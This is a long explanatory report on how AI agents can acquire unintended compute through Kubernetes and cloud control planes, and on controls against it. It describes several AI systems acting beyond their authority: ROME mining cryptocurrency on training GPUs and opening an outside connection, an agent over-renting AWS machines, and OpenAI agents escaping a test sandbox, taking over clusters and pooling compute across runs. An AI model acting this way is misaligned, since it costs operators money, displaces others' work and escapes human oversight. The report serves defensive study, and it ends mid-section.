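# Preventing AI agents from acquiring compute through cloud orchestration and scheduling systems

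## How clouds and clusters hand out computing power

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, to act over many steps. Companies and laboratories now give agents work that system administrators and research engineers used to do, including starting training jobs, reading logs, and adding machines when a service slows down. An agent needs permission to use computers for this work, and a permission broad enough for the job may also let it obtain far more computing power than the job requires. Preventing this is partly a computer security problem, because people have been stealing computing power for years, and partly an AI safety problem, because an agent may take the extra capacity without anyone asking it to.

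Computing power, or compute, here mostly means GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Two kinds of system hand it out. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents machines to customers through a programming interface. Kubernetes, widely used open-source software, runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each has a control plane, the part that receives requests to create, change or delete resources. An agent gets compute the same way an engineer's script does, by sending the control plane a request.

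The checks on such requests were developed for people and conventional software. A reviewer can read an ordinary automation program's code and work out what it will request. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) describes an agent on Kubernetes as a new kind of principal (the security term for anything that can hold permissions), because its behavior depends on a model, a prompt and every piece of text it reads during a task.

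### One GPU request from start to finish

In an ordinary case, a research team asks an agent to fine-tune a small model, which takes one GPU for an afternoon. The team works in its own namespace, a named division of the cluster to which administrators can attach permissions and limits. The agent asks Kubernetes to create a pod, the smallest unit of work that Kubernetes places on a machine, and requests one GPU in the pod's specification. According to Kubernetes' *Schedule GPUs*, once an administrator has installed the chip vendor's drivers and plugin, the cluster treats GPUs as a countable resource, and a pod's specification lists the number of GPUs much as it lists the amount of memory.

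The control plane first establishes who sent a request. Programs identify themselves with a service account, an identity for software instead of people, which in Kubernetes belongs to a single namespace. By default, a pod automatically receives a credential for its service account. In current versions, this credential is a short-lived token that Kubernetes keeps replacing, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes. The control plane checks the token and either turns it into a username or rejects the request. A valid token shows which account the request comes from, but not whether the program holding the token should have it, or what the agent read earlier that led it to make the request.

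The next step is a permission check, which the Kubernetes documentation says is based on the username, the action, and the object that the action affects. The request proceeds if an existing policy allows that combination. Administrators commonly write these policies as roles, which are sets of permissions they can give to a person, a program or a machine. Under role-based access control (RBAC), as described in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions are cumulative and there are no "deny" rules. An agent with two roles can therefore do whatever either of them allows, and adding a third role cannot remove any of those permissions. The broadest built-in role, cluster-admin, allows any action on any resource when an administrator grants it across the whole cluster.

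Because permissions are additive, the first grant is the important one, and it should follow the principle of least privilege, which holds that an identity should have only the permissions its current task needs. In Kubernetes, the default service account in each namespace can do almost nothing beyond discovering which interfaces exist, so an agent can create pods only if somebody has allowed it to. But even a carefully written role cannot limit how much compute each pod requests. The permission check covers whether the agent may create pods in the team's namespace, but it does not read the pod's specification, so it treats a request for one GPU the same as a request for eight. Podala Narasimha points out that a role similarly cannot let an agent resize a service while forbidding it to resize the service to zero.

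Admission control fills much of the gap because its checks can read the specification. They run after the control plane has authorized the sender and before it stores the object, and they can reject or alter the request. Any one admission check can block a request, whereas a cluster with several authorization modules needs only one of them to approve it.

One of the admission checks enforces the quota, a ceiling on how much of a resource an account, project or namespace may hold at once. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a namespace limited to four GPUs. If the team's other jobs already hold three, the agent's request for one more passes and the next request fails. The quota limits only the amount held, so a GPU mining cryptocurrency counts the same as one training a model. The check has no effect in a namespace where no administrator has set a quota, and Kubernetes' *Policies*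 warns that containers (the packaged programs inside pods) run with unbounded compute resources by default. Lowering a quota doesn't reclaim capacity, because existing pods keep running.

After Kubernetes accepts the pod and writes it to storage, the scheduler chooses a machine to run it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler first filters out machines that cannot meet the pod's requirements, such as those without a free GPU. It then scores the rest and assigns the pod to the highest scorer, breaking ties at random. If no machine fits, the pod waits. Every job passes through the scheduler, but the scoring does not consider whether anybody wanted the job.

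On many clusters, pods don't wait long for a machine, because an autoscaler adds and removes machines as demand changes. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* explains that when a pod doesn't fit on any existing machine, the autoscaler calls the cloud provider's interface to create one that is large enough, usually a virtual machine. The operator can limit this growth. In Google's managed version of Kubernetes, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling*, the operator sets a minimum and maximum size for a group of machines, and the autoscaler adjusts the size within that range. It adds and removes machines based on the resources pods request, not directly on what they use, so an idle pod that has reserved a GPU can keep its machine running just as a busy one would.

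The last step is billing, which determines who owes money and how much. Under the standard terms for EC2, the AWS service that rents virtual machines, customers pay a fixed price per second while a machine runs, with a 60-second minimum and no further commitment (AWS, *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*). The bill comes after the computation, and an invoice line for an afternoon of GPU time does not show what the GPU computed.

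The agent gets its GPU, the model trains, and the team pays a modest sum. Every step worked as designed, but no person or component compared the request with the task the team had in mind. A machine can check identity, permission, specification, total, fit and price against a record. The team's intention is in a chat message or somebody's head, and the control plane can enforce it only to the extent that an administrator has already translated it into a role, quota or admission rule.

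### Machines already paid for and machines for rent

When an agent requests too much compute, the consequences depend on where the compute comes from. Kubernetes' designers intended resource quotas for teams that share a cluster with a fixed number of machines. The organization has already bought or leased those machines, so an agent that takes too many GPUs adds little to the bill. It cannot take more than the cluster contains, but it can leave too few GPUs for other teams. If the namespaces' quotas add up to more than the cluster's capacity, Kubernetes serves requests in the order they arrive, so a team that asks late may get none.

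A single cloud customer is unlikely to reach such a physical limit. An agent with permission to launch machines can call the cloud interface directly, and each successful call starts a machine that the customer must pay for. No colleagues are waiting in a queue who might complain. The main limits on the bill are the provider's quota for the account and any spending controls the customer has added. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* sets separate quotas for each geographical region. The customer also decides when a rented machine stops, so a machine that an agent launches and forgets continues to incur charges.

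Renting a cloud machine can bring permissions as well as processing power, because the machine may have its own role that programs on it can use. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same authorized call to create a machine can return one with a narrow role for reading the task's data, or one attached to a much broader identity. The purchase record can be identical in both cases.

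An autoscaler connects the two arrangements. An agent with no cloud permissions, only the right to create pods in one namespace, can still cause the autoscaler to rent machines with the autoscaler's own credentials. An administrator who reviews the agent's role will see nothing in it about spending money. In such a cluster, the namespace quota acts as a spending limit, even if nobody intended it as one. Kubernetes expresses quotas in absolute numbers, so the limit does not rise automatically when the cluster adds machines.

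### Four ways to get compute that nobody intended

An agent can end up with unintended compute by using its allotted GPUs for something else, renting too much with valid permissions, using authority that nobody gave it, or opening new accounts. These cases differ in what the agent was entitled to do, and that determines which checks along the request path could have stopped it.

An agent can misuse the GPUs it has been allotted without making a new request. The identity, permission, quota and scheduling controls all worked correctly when the job started. The clearest published example is in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME. *Let It Flow* reports that during training, the agent diverted GPU capacity meant for that training to mining cryptocurrency, while the number of GPUs allocated stayed the same. Controls for this category have to monitor the running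 job, for instance through egress control, which limits the outside addresses a workload may contact.

An agent that rents too much with valid permissions does go through the control plane, and its requests pass every check there. It uses its own identity and a role that somebody gave it on purpose; only the quantity, type of machine or duration is out of proportion to the task. Podala Narasimha's list of threats includes runaway actions of this sort, in which an agent repeatedly rescales a service or runs so many parallel processes that it exhausts a quota or budget. Ceilings matter most here because the amount is the only thing wrong with the request.

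An agent uses authority it was never given when it takes over another identity's credentials or gets around a control to gain rights that no administrator granted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests gained administrator access to one of its Kubernetes clusters, along with access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The control plane treats a request made with someone else's valid credential as authorized. Quotas also offer less protection, since an agent with full administrative rights can change them.

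The boundary with over-renting is not always clear. Suppose a hurried engineer gives an agent cluster-admin, and the agent uses all of the cluster's capacity. Nobody intended it to have that much compute, but the engineer gave it the authority to take it, so the case belongs with valid permissions. With a narrower role, the same agent would have had to bypass access controls to take as much. Least privilege therefore limits how much an agent can take by mistake. It also makes taking more than that visibly different from using granted permissions, because the attempt may leave failed requests and unfamiliar identities in the cluster's records.

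An agent can avoid an organization's roles and quotas by opening new accounts with a cloud provider. Those limits apply to an account, and each new account starts with its own allowance. The employer's administrators may not know that the new account exists. Zhu and Wang give a small example in which a task permits one active worker, but an agent registers under four aliases and gets four free workers. A spending limit doesn't prevent this because the total price is zero. The provider is best placed to notice, through a know-your-customer check, the identity verification that some providers require before they serve a customer.

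Real incidents can involve more than one of these. An agent may use a stolen credential to rent machines, or it might need someone else's payment card to open a new account. Agents can also gain compute without adding machines. OpenAI's agents found ways to leave messages for one another across test runs that the company meant to keep separate, which let them pool the computing power of those runs. Each run stayed within its own allotment, but together they put more compute into a single problem than anyone had authorized.

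### Why extra compute matters

The most immediate harm, and the easiest to measure, is financial. *Let It Flow* lists higher operating costs as an effect of the mining, along with legal and reputational exposure, which can continue after the bill is paid.

The work that an unwanted job displaces is harder to see. While one job holds GPUs, other jobs can't use them and may have to wait. A cluster may also stop jobs that are already running. Kubernetes supports this through preemption, which its *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction* page defines as terminating lower-priority pods so that higher-priority pods can run. An unwanted job with a high priority could therefore stop a wanted one partway through.

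The concern particular to AI is unsupervised computation. Developers oversee their agents on the systems where they expect them to run, by logging tool calls, monitoring the model's written reasoning, and keeping a way to shut the process down. An agent working on a machine they don't know about escapes some or all of this oversight. Zhu and Wang note that public evaluations already treat obtaining resources and deploying onto compute as components of autonomous replication, which is an agent's ability to set up running copies of itself. Capability is also a concern. OpenAI judged that pooling work and compute made its agents far more capable together than any one of them would have been alone.

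An agent can do all of this without wanting compute for its own sake. The OpenAI agents were looking for answers to a test that the company had assigned them, and access to more systems was a means to that end. Other cases need no strategy. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes "benign failure", in which a model's error or a feedback loop causes the damage without an adversary. An attacker can also plant instructions in a log line or a support ticket that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. The mining in *Let It Flow* fits none of these descriptions well, since it was neither requested in the task prompts nor needed for the tasks.

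Podala Narasimha proposes designing every control as though an attacker already fully controlled the agent. The paper does not measure how well the resulting defenses work, and the assumption is harsh for an agent that has only misjudged how many machines a job needs. But the request path partly supports the assumption, because a request can contain the same username, action and pod specification whether the agent is diligent, confused or directed by an attacker, and a quota of four GPUs blocks a fifth in all three cases.

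## Alibaba's ROME: an agent that mined cryptocurrency on its training GPUs

The agent in *Let It Flow* mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that its developers, a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had already set aside for training. A quota that kept the agent from getting more GPUs would not have prevented this. The public record of the incident is a few paragraphs in section 3.1.4 of *Let It Flow*, a long technical report on building coding agents. Almost everything published about the incident since then interprets those paragraphs.

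ROME is a 30-billion-parameter model that carries out multi-step coding tasks with software tools and terminal commands, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Because these attempts can involve running real code, they take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the code's effects.

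### From firewall alerts to tool calls

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers write that they first noticed the problem through this security monitoring rather than through their training curves, which show how well a model is learning.

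The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a misconfigured rule on outgoing traffic or an intruder. An intruder was plausible because people who break into cloud servers often use them for mining. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they found that the agent had initiated the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. In the instance they considered most striking, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access to the server.

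The agent used GPU capacity that the team had already provisioned. The developers do not mention any additional machines, a larger allocation, or an attempt to get around a scheduler or quota. A quota therefore offered no protection, and a lower one would have reduced the amount the agent could divert only by shrinking the training run as well.

The agent could mine cryptocurrency because it could run code on a machine with both a GPU and a route to the internet. The developers don't explain how sandboxed code reached the GPUs. Many coding tasks don't need a GPU, so if the sandboxes had GPU access by mistake, the simplest fix would have been to remove it. If the tasks did need GPUs, the team would have had to check what ran on them.

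It is also unclear how the mining ended. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME was stopped, but section 3.1.4 does not describe this happening.

### Gaps in the evidence

The developers don't report how many GPU-hours the mining used, what it cost, which currency was mined or how much. It could have occupied one GPU for minutes or hundreds of GPUs for days. The developers write that they gathered the logs from the entire dataset and analyzed them statistically, but section 3.1.4 lists only the resulting categories, without counts. They also publish no transcripts from the episodes.

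As far as is known, the developers have not publicly filled these gaps. They uploaded the report on December 31, 2025, but it drew little notice until March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. Neither The Block nor Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, got an immediate reply from the team or Alibaba. *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column in The Age that also appears on QOSHE, notes the lack of a response too. The columnist cites the absence of peer review and the scant detail about the mining as reasons for doubt, but thinks it plausible that an agent would try this.

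The OECD incident database entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* adds nothing to the developers' own account, though it could be mistaken for a second source. The page labels its summary as AI-generated. The explanation of why the event counts as an incident is also AI-generated, and it discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit and deleted emails without mentioning ROME.

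*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agent incidents from later in 2026, rates confidence that an agent performed an action separately from confidence in the stated reason. Its example is a set of incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during security exercises. Anthropic first called these closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation, but later concluded that the models' reasoning about this was biased. The company's explanation changed, but there was never any doubt about which models had acted. For ROME, the timestamps and logs are fair evidence that the agent's activity set off the mining, but there is much less evidence for any explanation of why.

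Even the agent's identity is less certain than the news coverage suggests. *Let It Flow* describes the incident in its part on preparing training data, in a passage that opens with the team generating trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent working on a task. To generate them, the team ran several agent frameworks with different language models, using stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, as teachers. The same passage also refers to reinforcement learning records and attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, which would point to ROME, but it only ever refers to "the agent". If one of the other models did the mining while producing data, ROME's training cannot be the cause.

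A more serious rival explanation is that the agent unknowingly ran malicious software. A commenter replying to sfv in the LessWrong thread *sfv s shortform* asked why the developers ruled out a malicious package the agent had installed. The commenter pointed out that the outside connection would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker trying to get in and look for ways to mine.

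The timestamps don't establish whether the agent chose to mine or unknowingly installed a malicious package. A malicious package would also start its traffic when the agent called a tool to install or run it, and the traffic would return at irregular intervals whenever another task used the same package. The team's tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, so there were many possible sources for such a package. However, the developers suspected an outside compromise from the start, had the full logs, and still concluded that the agent had initiated the activity. They may have seen it write the mining setup itself. But their published wording, that the agent initiated steps that "led to these network actions", is consistent with both explanations.

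In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test explanations like these by rebuilding reported incidents offline, along with a matched control, a copy of the environment that lacks only the suspected cause. They run agents in both and compare how often the harm occurs. For ROME, this would mean repeating the affected tasks with the original packages and again with clean copies. If mining appeared only with the originals, the packages would be to blame. Outsiders can't run this test because the developers haven't identified the tasks.

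Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources. The sources contradicted only 2 records, and another 76 needed corrections, usually to a number, a date or a model name. This is mildly reassuring about whether something like the reported event happened, but less so about the details, and for ROME there is no more detailed source to check them against.

### Whether the agent was seeking resources

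The developers describe the behavior as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" but do not define the phrase. It is ambiguous because "instrumental" implies that the mining was a means to a goal, while a side effect may serve no goal. The developers also write that the assigned tasks did not require the mining, which makes it hard to say what goal it would have served.

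An old argument in AI safety supports interpreting the incident as resource-seeking. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any objective, so a capable agent may pursue them whatever its task is. Semafor connects this idea, known as "convergent instrumental goals", to the incident. ROME's reported behavior fits the prediction fairly well. The agent probed the internal network, opened a route to the outside and used GPU time to mine cryptocurrency, all without being prompted to. The behavior also recurred over several runs, which makes a single random error unlikely. Reinforcement learning might have strengthened the behavior if it happened to accompany successful attempts, even if it contributed nothing to them.

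However, the account doesn't show that the agent benefited. Mining uses computing power to earn money, so it would have left the agent with less compute for its task, unless the agent planned to buy more later. The developers report no attempt to buy anything. They don't mention who controlled the wallet that would have received the coins, or whether the episodes with mining scored better than the others. The team used software tests to judge its coding tasks, and having cryptocurrency would not help a program pass them.

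A model could also produce mining commands without pursuing any goal. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have included material on cryptocurrency mining, though it notes that the trigger is unclear. The team collected terminal sessions from developer forums, some of them on system administration. An agent trained on many such sessions might reproduce a familiar sequence of commands in the wrong place, as language models do when they insert irrelevant boilerplate into code.

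Some press coverage gave reasons for the mining that the developers' account does not establish. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing resources and money would help with its tasks. Live Science rejected the idea of a conscious decision but described the mining as a way of reaching a high score.

The most informative missing fact is where the wallet came from. An address supplied by a software package would point to a human thief, while a wallet the agent created for itself would make resource-seeking much more credible. The agent's written reasoning from before the mining began would also help, although *Deviant Machines* treats such reasoning as a model's account of its actions, which may not match what caused them. On present evidence, an agent's activity probably led to mining on GPUs meant for training, and resource-seeking is one of several possible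 explanations. The incident is weak evidence that trained agents develop a drive to acquire compute, but better evidence that a team can lose GPU time to its own agent without seeing the loss in the training results.

### Which controls bear on the case

Most of the useful controls don't depend on how that dispute ends, because they act on the running workload and not on the agent's reasons. Egress control is the most direct. A mining program has to exchange data with outside computers to earn anything, so limiting a sandbox to a short list of approved addresses would remove the profit. It might not save the GPU time, since a program could keep computing with nowhere to send the results. Alibaba's firewall reported violations of a network traffic policy, but the developers do not make clear whether it blocked the traffic or only raised alerts. The violations recurred over several runs, which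 suggests that the first response did not remove the cause.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers whether checking records of ROME's tool calls against a declared list of allowed hosts would have caught the outside connection. An auditor could have flagged the connection if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination. The check would have missed a connection opened from inside a shell command, and any GPU use that did not go through a tool. Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, so the network is a better place to enforce the list. In ROME's case, a network firewall did raise the alarm.

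A utilization graph does little to distinguish mining from training, because both keep GPUs busy. A team could instead record each GPU's purpose, including the training run it serves and the programs that should be using it, and compare this record with the programs actually running. That would have addressed the diversion whether the miner came from the agent or from a package. The record would have to be specific, because an entry that said only "reinforcement learning" could cover any code the agent ran during an episode, including a miner. The ROME team's sandbox software can already report each sandbox's resource consumption, which is part of the data such a check needs, but the developers do not mention whether those figures showed anything unusual.

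The team found the cause by matching security alerts to agent logs, but only after the alerts had recurred. The firewall could identify a training server, but the reinforcement learning records were needed to identify an episode, and the people who respond to firewall alerts often don't have access to those records. If each sandbox had had its own network identity, and every alert had included the episode number, staff could have started with the right logs on the first morning. They would still have had to read the logs closely to tell whether the mining came from the agent itself or from a software package.

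### The developers' response

The developers describe responding by creating safety training data (section 3.1.4). They sorted the problems they had found into three categories: harmful actions, failure to stay within set boundaries, and behavior that people cannot audit or trust. They then collected, bought and generated example scenarios, and built a system that hid hazards in otherwise normal tasks. A code-editing task, for instance, might steer the agent toward changing protected system files as a shortcut. The hazards came through the prompt, the tools or the code repository, and those in the repository included malicious files and vulnerable dependencies. For each scenario, the team produced an example solution that avoided the hazard, for use in later training.

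Axios and Live Science both report that the team also tightened the restrictions on ROME, but Section 3.1.4 does not describe any new restriction on the network, the sandbox or the GPUs. It also gives no rate of unsafe behavior before or after the safety training. Such training may make an agent less likely to start mining or to trust a suspicious package, but it does not remove access to the GPU or the internet, so an agent that made the same mistake again could still use both. The developers later deployed ROME in production.

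## An AWS bill of $6,531: an agent that rented too much with valid credentials

In May 2026, an AI agent with full access to its operator's AWS account ran up a reported bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. The agent rented new machines, and its credentials allowed every rental, whereas the mining in the ROME case used GPUs that the developers already had. The operator wanted an index of DN42, a hobby network whose members practice with the routing technology that connects the internet's large networks.

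The main account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a DN42 participant who did not run the agent. The operator's own statements are hard to check. Logan Kelly, who wrote about the case for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, found that the original posts either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. The size of the bill and the explanation for it are therefore based on the operator's statements, as Lan Tian relays them.

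### From a registration request to a card charge

On May 9, an account called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. The sender introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked an administrator to register it with the network, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It also said it had a deadline, since its operator's AWS key would expire the following week. The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the issue.

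The agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines for the scan, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Each has 48 virtual processors (vCPUs) and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent also added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. Its stated aim was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

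More bandwidth would not have made an exhaustive scan possible. DN42 draws its IPv6 addresses from a range of 2^120, and sending one 64-byte packet to each at 20 gigabits per second would take about 10^21 years. A practical scanner has to pick out the few addresses likely to be in use, which takes very little bandwidth.

The agent set up its machines with CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates a set of resources, called a stack, from a template. The operator later blamed the bill on the agent repeatedly deploying the same template, which duplicated the machines, load balancers and functions. Applying a template to an existing stack normally only updates it, so the agent probably created a new stack each time.

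The operator learned of the spending from credit card charges. About a day after the first request, the operator stopped the agent and wrote on DN42's site that the cost was too high. An email sent to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later included the $6,531.30 figure and a request for cryptocurrency donations. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894, about 29% of the original. The reduction was a concession after the fact, so other customers can't count on one.

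Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent sought computing power for its own sake. It rented the machines for the job it had been given, badly overestimated what the job needed, and then seems to have repeated the order by mistake. Podala Narasimha's term "benign failure" fits the case well. In the chat logs that Lan Tian published, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might well have chosen a smaller machine, but the AWS account would still have had no effective limit on the damage from another mistake.

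### What the five machines cost

Five machines running for 24 hours add up to 120 machine-hours. Vantage's price page for the *m8gn.12xlarge*, a closely related machine with the same number of vCPUs and a much faster network connection, lists $3.492 an hour. The agent's machines probably cost less, but even at that rate, 120 machine-hours come to about $419, or 6% of the bill.

Repeated deployment could account for the rest, but only if the agent deployed the original five machines many times over. At the same price, $6,531.30 buys about 1,870 machine-hours, enough to run 78 machines, or nearly 16 sets of the original five, for a full day. Sets that started later in the day would have run for less time, so the agent would have needed even more of them.

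The number of machines could also have been smaller, because the load balancers, functions and network traffic cost money too. One part of Lan Tian's account is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and AWS charges for much of the data that leaves its network, so some DN42 members may have added to the bill on purpose. Neither InfoQ nor Kelly gives an itemized bill, so we don't know how much of the total came from duplicated machines.

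### Quotas and who can raise them

AWS counts its regional quotas for ordinary rented machines in vCPUs. Five m8g.12xlarge machines use 240 vCPUs, so if all five ran at once in one region, the account's quota there was at least 240. Running 78 of them at once would require a quota of 3,744 vCPUs. Neither InfoQ nor Kelly reports the account's quota or whether the agent reached it.

A quota is a hard limit because AWS checks it when a launch request arrives and refuses any launch that would exceed it. The check doesn't depend on billing data, so it works from the first minute. But the customer can ask AWS for a higher quota, and software can send that request. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent that predicts when an account will run out of quota and requests an increase before a service needs it. That request is the only change the agent can make through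 AWS's interface, and it requires approval and is subject to a hard cap.

The DN42 agent had full access to its account, so it could presumably have sent the same request with no approval step. An operator who relies on a quota as a safety limit should withhold that permission from the agent. Engineers who run a growing service also want plenty of unused quota so that the service never fails during a busy period, but a runaway agent can use up all of it.

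Customers can add their own limit with a service control policy, which sets the maximum permissions available in an organization's accounts. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends using these policies to block expensive machine types, arguing that an agent limited to small machines "caps its own damage." In the DN42 case, such a policy could have blocked the first launch. But it doesn't limit the number of small machines, so an agent stuck in a loop could still run up a large bill unless a quota stopped it.

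InfoQ suggests giving each agent its own account within the organization, so that a strict policy doesn't interfere with other work. The agent also can't change the policy, because administrators set it from outside the agent's account. Someone with a single personal account would have to create an organization first.

### Budget alerts and billing delay

Budgets measure money, which is what most customers want to limit, but they depend on data that arrives late. AWS says its billing console takes about 24 hours to update charges for active resources. AWS Budgets refreshes up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to the AWS documentation that Kelly quotes. In the same documentation, AWS warns that a customer may receive an alert some time after incurring the charge, and that costs may keep rising afterwards. AWS attributes the lag to the time between when a customer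 uses a resource and when AWS bills for it.

An alert only sends a message, and the machines keep running until somebody reads it and shuts them down. AWS also offers budget actions, which can respond automatically when spending crosses a threshold. In AWS's example, the action applies a policy that denies permission to create more resources. This would stop a loop like the DN42 agent's, but only after the spending appeared in the billing data, and machines already running would continue to cost money.

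InfoQ presents the DN42 case as evidence that billing controls are too slow for agents. Kelly is more careful, noting that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alert. The case therefore shows what can happen without an effective control, while the argument about delay rests on AWS's documentation. That documentation is enough, since an agent can launch many machines between two billing updates.

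AWS records a launch within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data, so InfoQ recommends alerts on the launches themselves. These alerts are still only warnings, but they can reach someone while the loss is small.

AWS introduced a faster spending control on December 1, 2026, but it would not have helped here. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* explains that the new AI budgets can block further use within minutes of reaching a limit, though the customer still pays for anything used in those minutes. At launch, the blocking covers only Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models, so it does not stop an agent from renting ordinary machines.

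A prepaid balance avoids the delay in principle, because the customer can't lose more than the deposit. But it only works if the provider meters usage quickly and cuts off service at zero. If the provider lets the balance go negative and charges the card for the difference, prepayment is just another warning. The expiry date on the DN42 agent's AWS key was an even weaker limit, because an expired key stops new requests but doesn't shut down machines the agent has already rented.

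Kelly argues that budgets should apply to each task, which none of these controls does. A quota or a service control policy doesn't account for how much a task has already spent, and an account-wide budget can stop other people's work when it takes effect. Kelly would set a budget for each task and check each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. Waxell sells a product of this kind, so it has an interest in the argument, but Kelly acknowledges that the checks don't apply to an agent that still holds its own cloud credentials and calls AWS directly. Waxell's own budget policy counts spending on model calls, not the cloud bill. The simplest measure on Kelly's list is to require a person to approve each launch. This needs no spending data, and an approver who saw the same template for the tenth time would probably have questioned it.

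### How price, number and delay determine the loss

If a group of identical machines starts at the same time, the loss is the hourly price of one machine times the number of machines times the hours until somebody stops them. A quota of Q vCPUs limits the agent to Q/v machines at once, rounded down, where v is the number of vCPUs in each machine.

Suppose an agent has to rent a machine for the earlier fine-tuning job, which needs one GPU for four hours. Clarifai's *Supported Cloud Instances* lists an AWS machine with one GPU at $5.26 an hour, so the job should cost about $21. The agent instead launches ten machines, each with eight GPUs and 192 vCPUs, at $33.16 an hour per machine, and leaves them running. The table gives the loss under three quotas, assuming the agent works in one region.

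| Quota | Machines running | Loss after 1 hour | Loss after 24 hours | Loss after 60 hours (a weekend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 vCPUs or more | 10 | $332 | $7,958 | $19,896 |
| 768 vCPUs | 4 | $133 | $3,183 | $7,958 |
| 192 vCPUs | 1 | $33 | $796 | $1,990 |

An alert that leads someone to act within an hour saves more than the tightest quota in the table does over a full day. But unlike the quota, the alert depends on someone being awake and paying attention. A quota of 32 vCPUs, just enough for the one-GPU machine that the job needs, would have blocked the eight-GPU machines. If the agent then rented the right machine and left it running for a full day, the bill would be $126.

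The quota limits hourly spending but not total spending. At 192 vCPUs, one forgotten eight-GPU machine costs nearly $24,000 over 30 days. Because each region has its own quota, an agent that can launch machines in five regions could spend five times as fast as the table shows. An automatic shutdown time on every machine would also limit the hours and, together with the quota, cap the cost of each launch.

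Delay matters even more when an agent keeps launching machines, as the DN42 agent reportedly did. If an agent starts one eight-GPU machine every hour, the first runs for the whole period and the last for only an hour. The total is 78 machine-hours, or $2,586, after 12 hours and 300 machine-hours, or $9,948, after 24. Doubling the delay nearly quadruples the loss because the number of machines and their average running time both roughly double. A quota of 768 vCPUs would block the fifth launch and limit the 24-hour loss to $2,984.

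After the incident, the DN42 operator promised to restart with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The slower scan would remove the agent's reason for choosing large machines. The restricted key matters more because it could prevent the agent from launching any machines. No public evidence shows that the operator made either change.

### A $1.8 million overrun at Amazon

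A larger case of overspending in 2026 involved an AI-written program, not an agent renting machines. The evidence is weak because the available account, 凤凰网's *亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (2026), is a Chinese repost that credits unnamed US media. It reports that an Amazon engineer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to write a program to match author information with product listings. The program had no limit on its calls to an AI model and kept sending requests in a loop. The cost reached $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and the project never went into use. Amazon noticed after five months, when staff reconciled the accounts.

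These figures imply an original budget of about $187,500 and average spending of roughly $12,000 a day. At that rate, a one-day delay in billing data would have mattered little. An ordinary alert set at the full budget would have gone off in the third week, when close to 90% of the eventual loss could still have been avoided. According to the same report, the team had no real-time cost alerts. Amazon now plans to slow or interrupt AI jobs automatically when their spending reaches a threshold.

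## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agents that gained control of Kubernetes clusters

Unlike the DN42 agent, which overspent using permissions its operator had granted, AI agents at OpenAI gained unauthorized administrative rights over Kubernetes clusters at two companies in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, the agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. About a week later, agents in the same testing program took full control of an OpenAI cluster.

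This incident is much better documented publicly than ROME or DN42. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on August 26, a month after Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a timeline from the victim's side. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two are not fully independent.

### How the agents left the test environment

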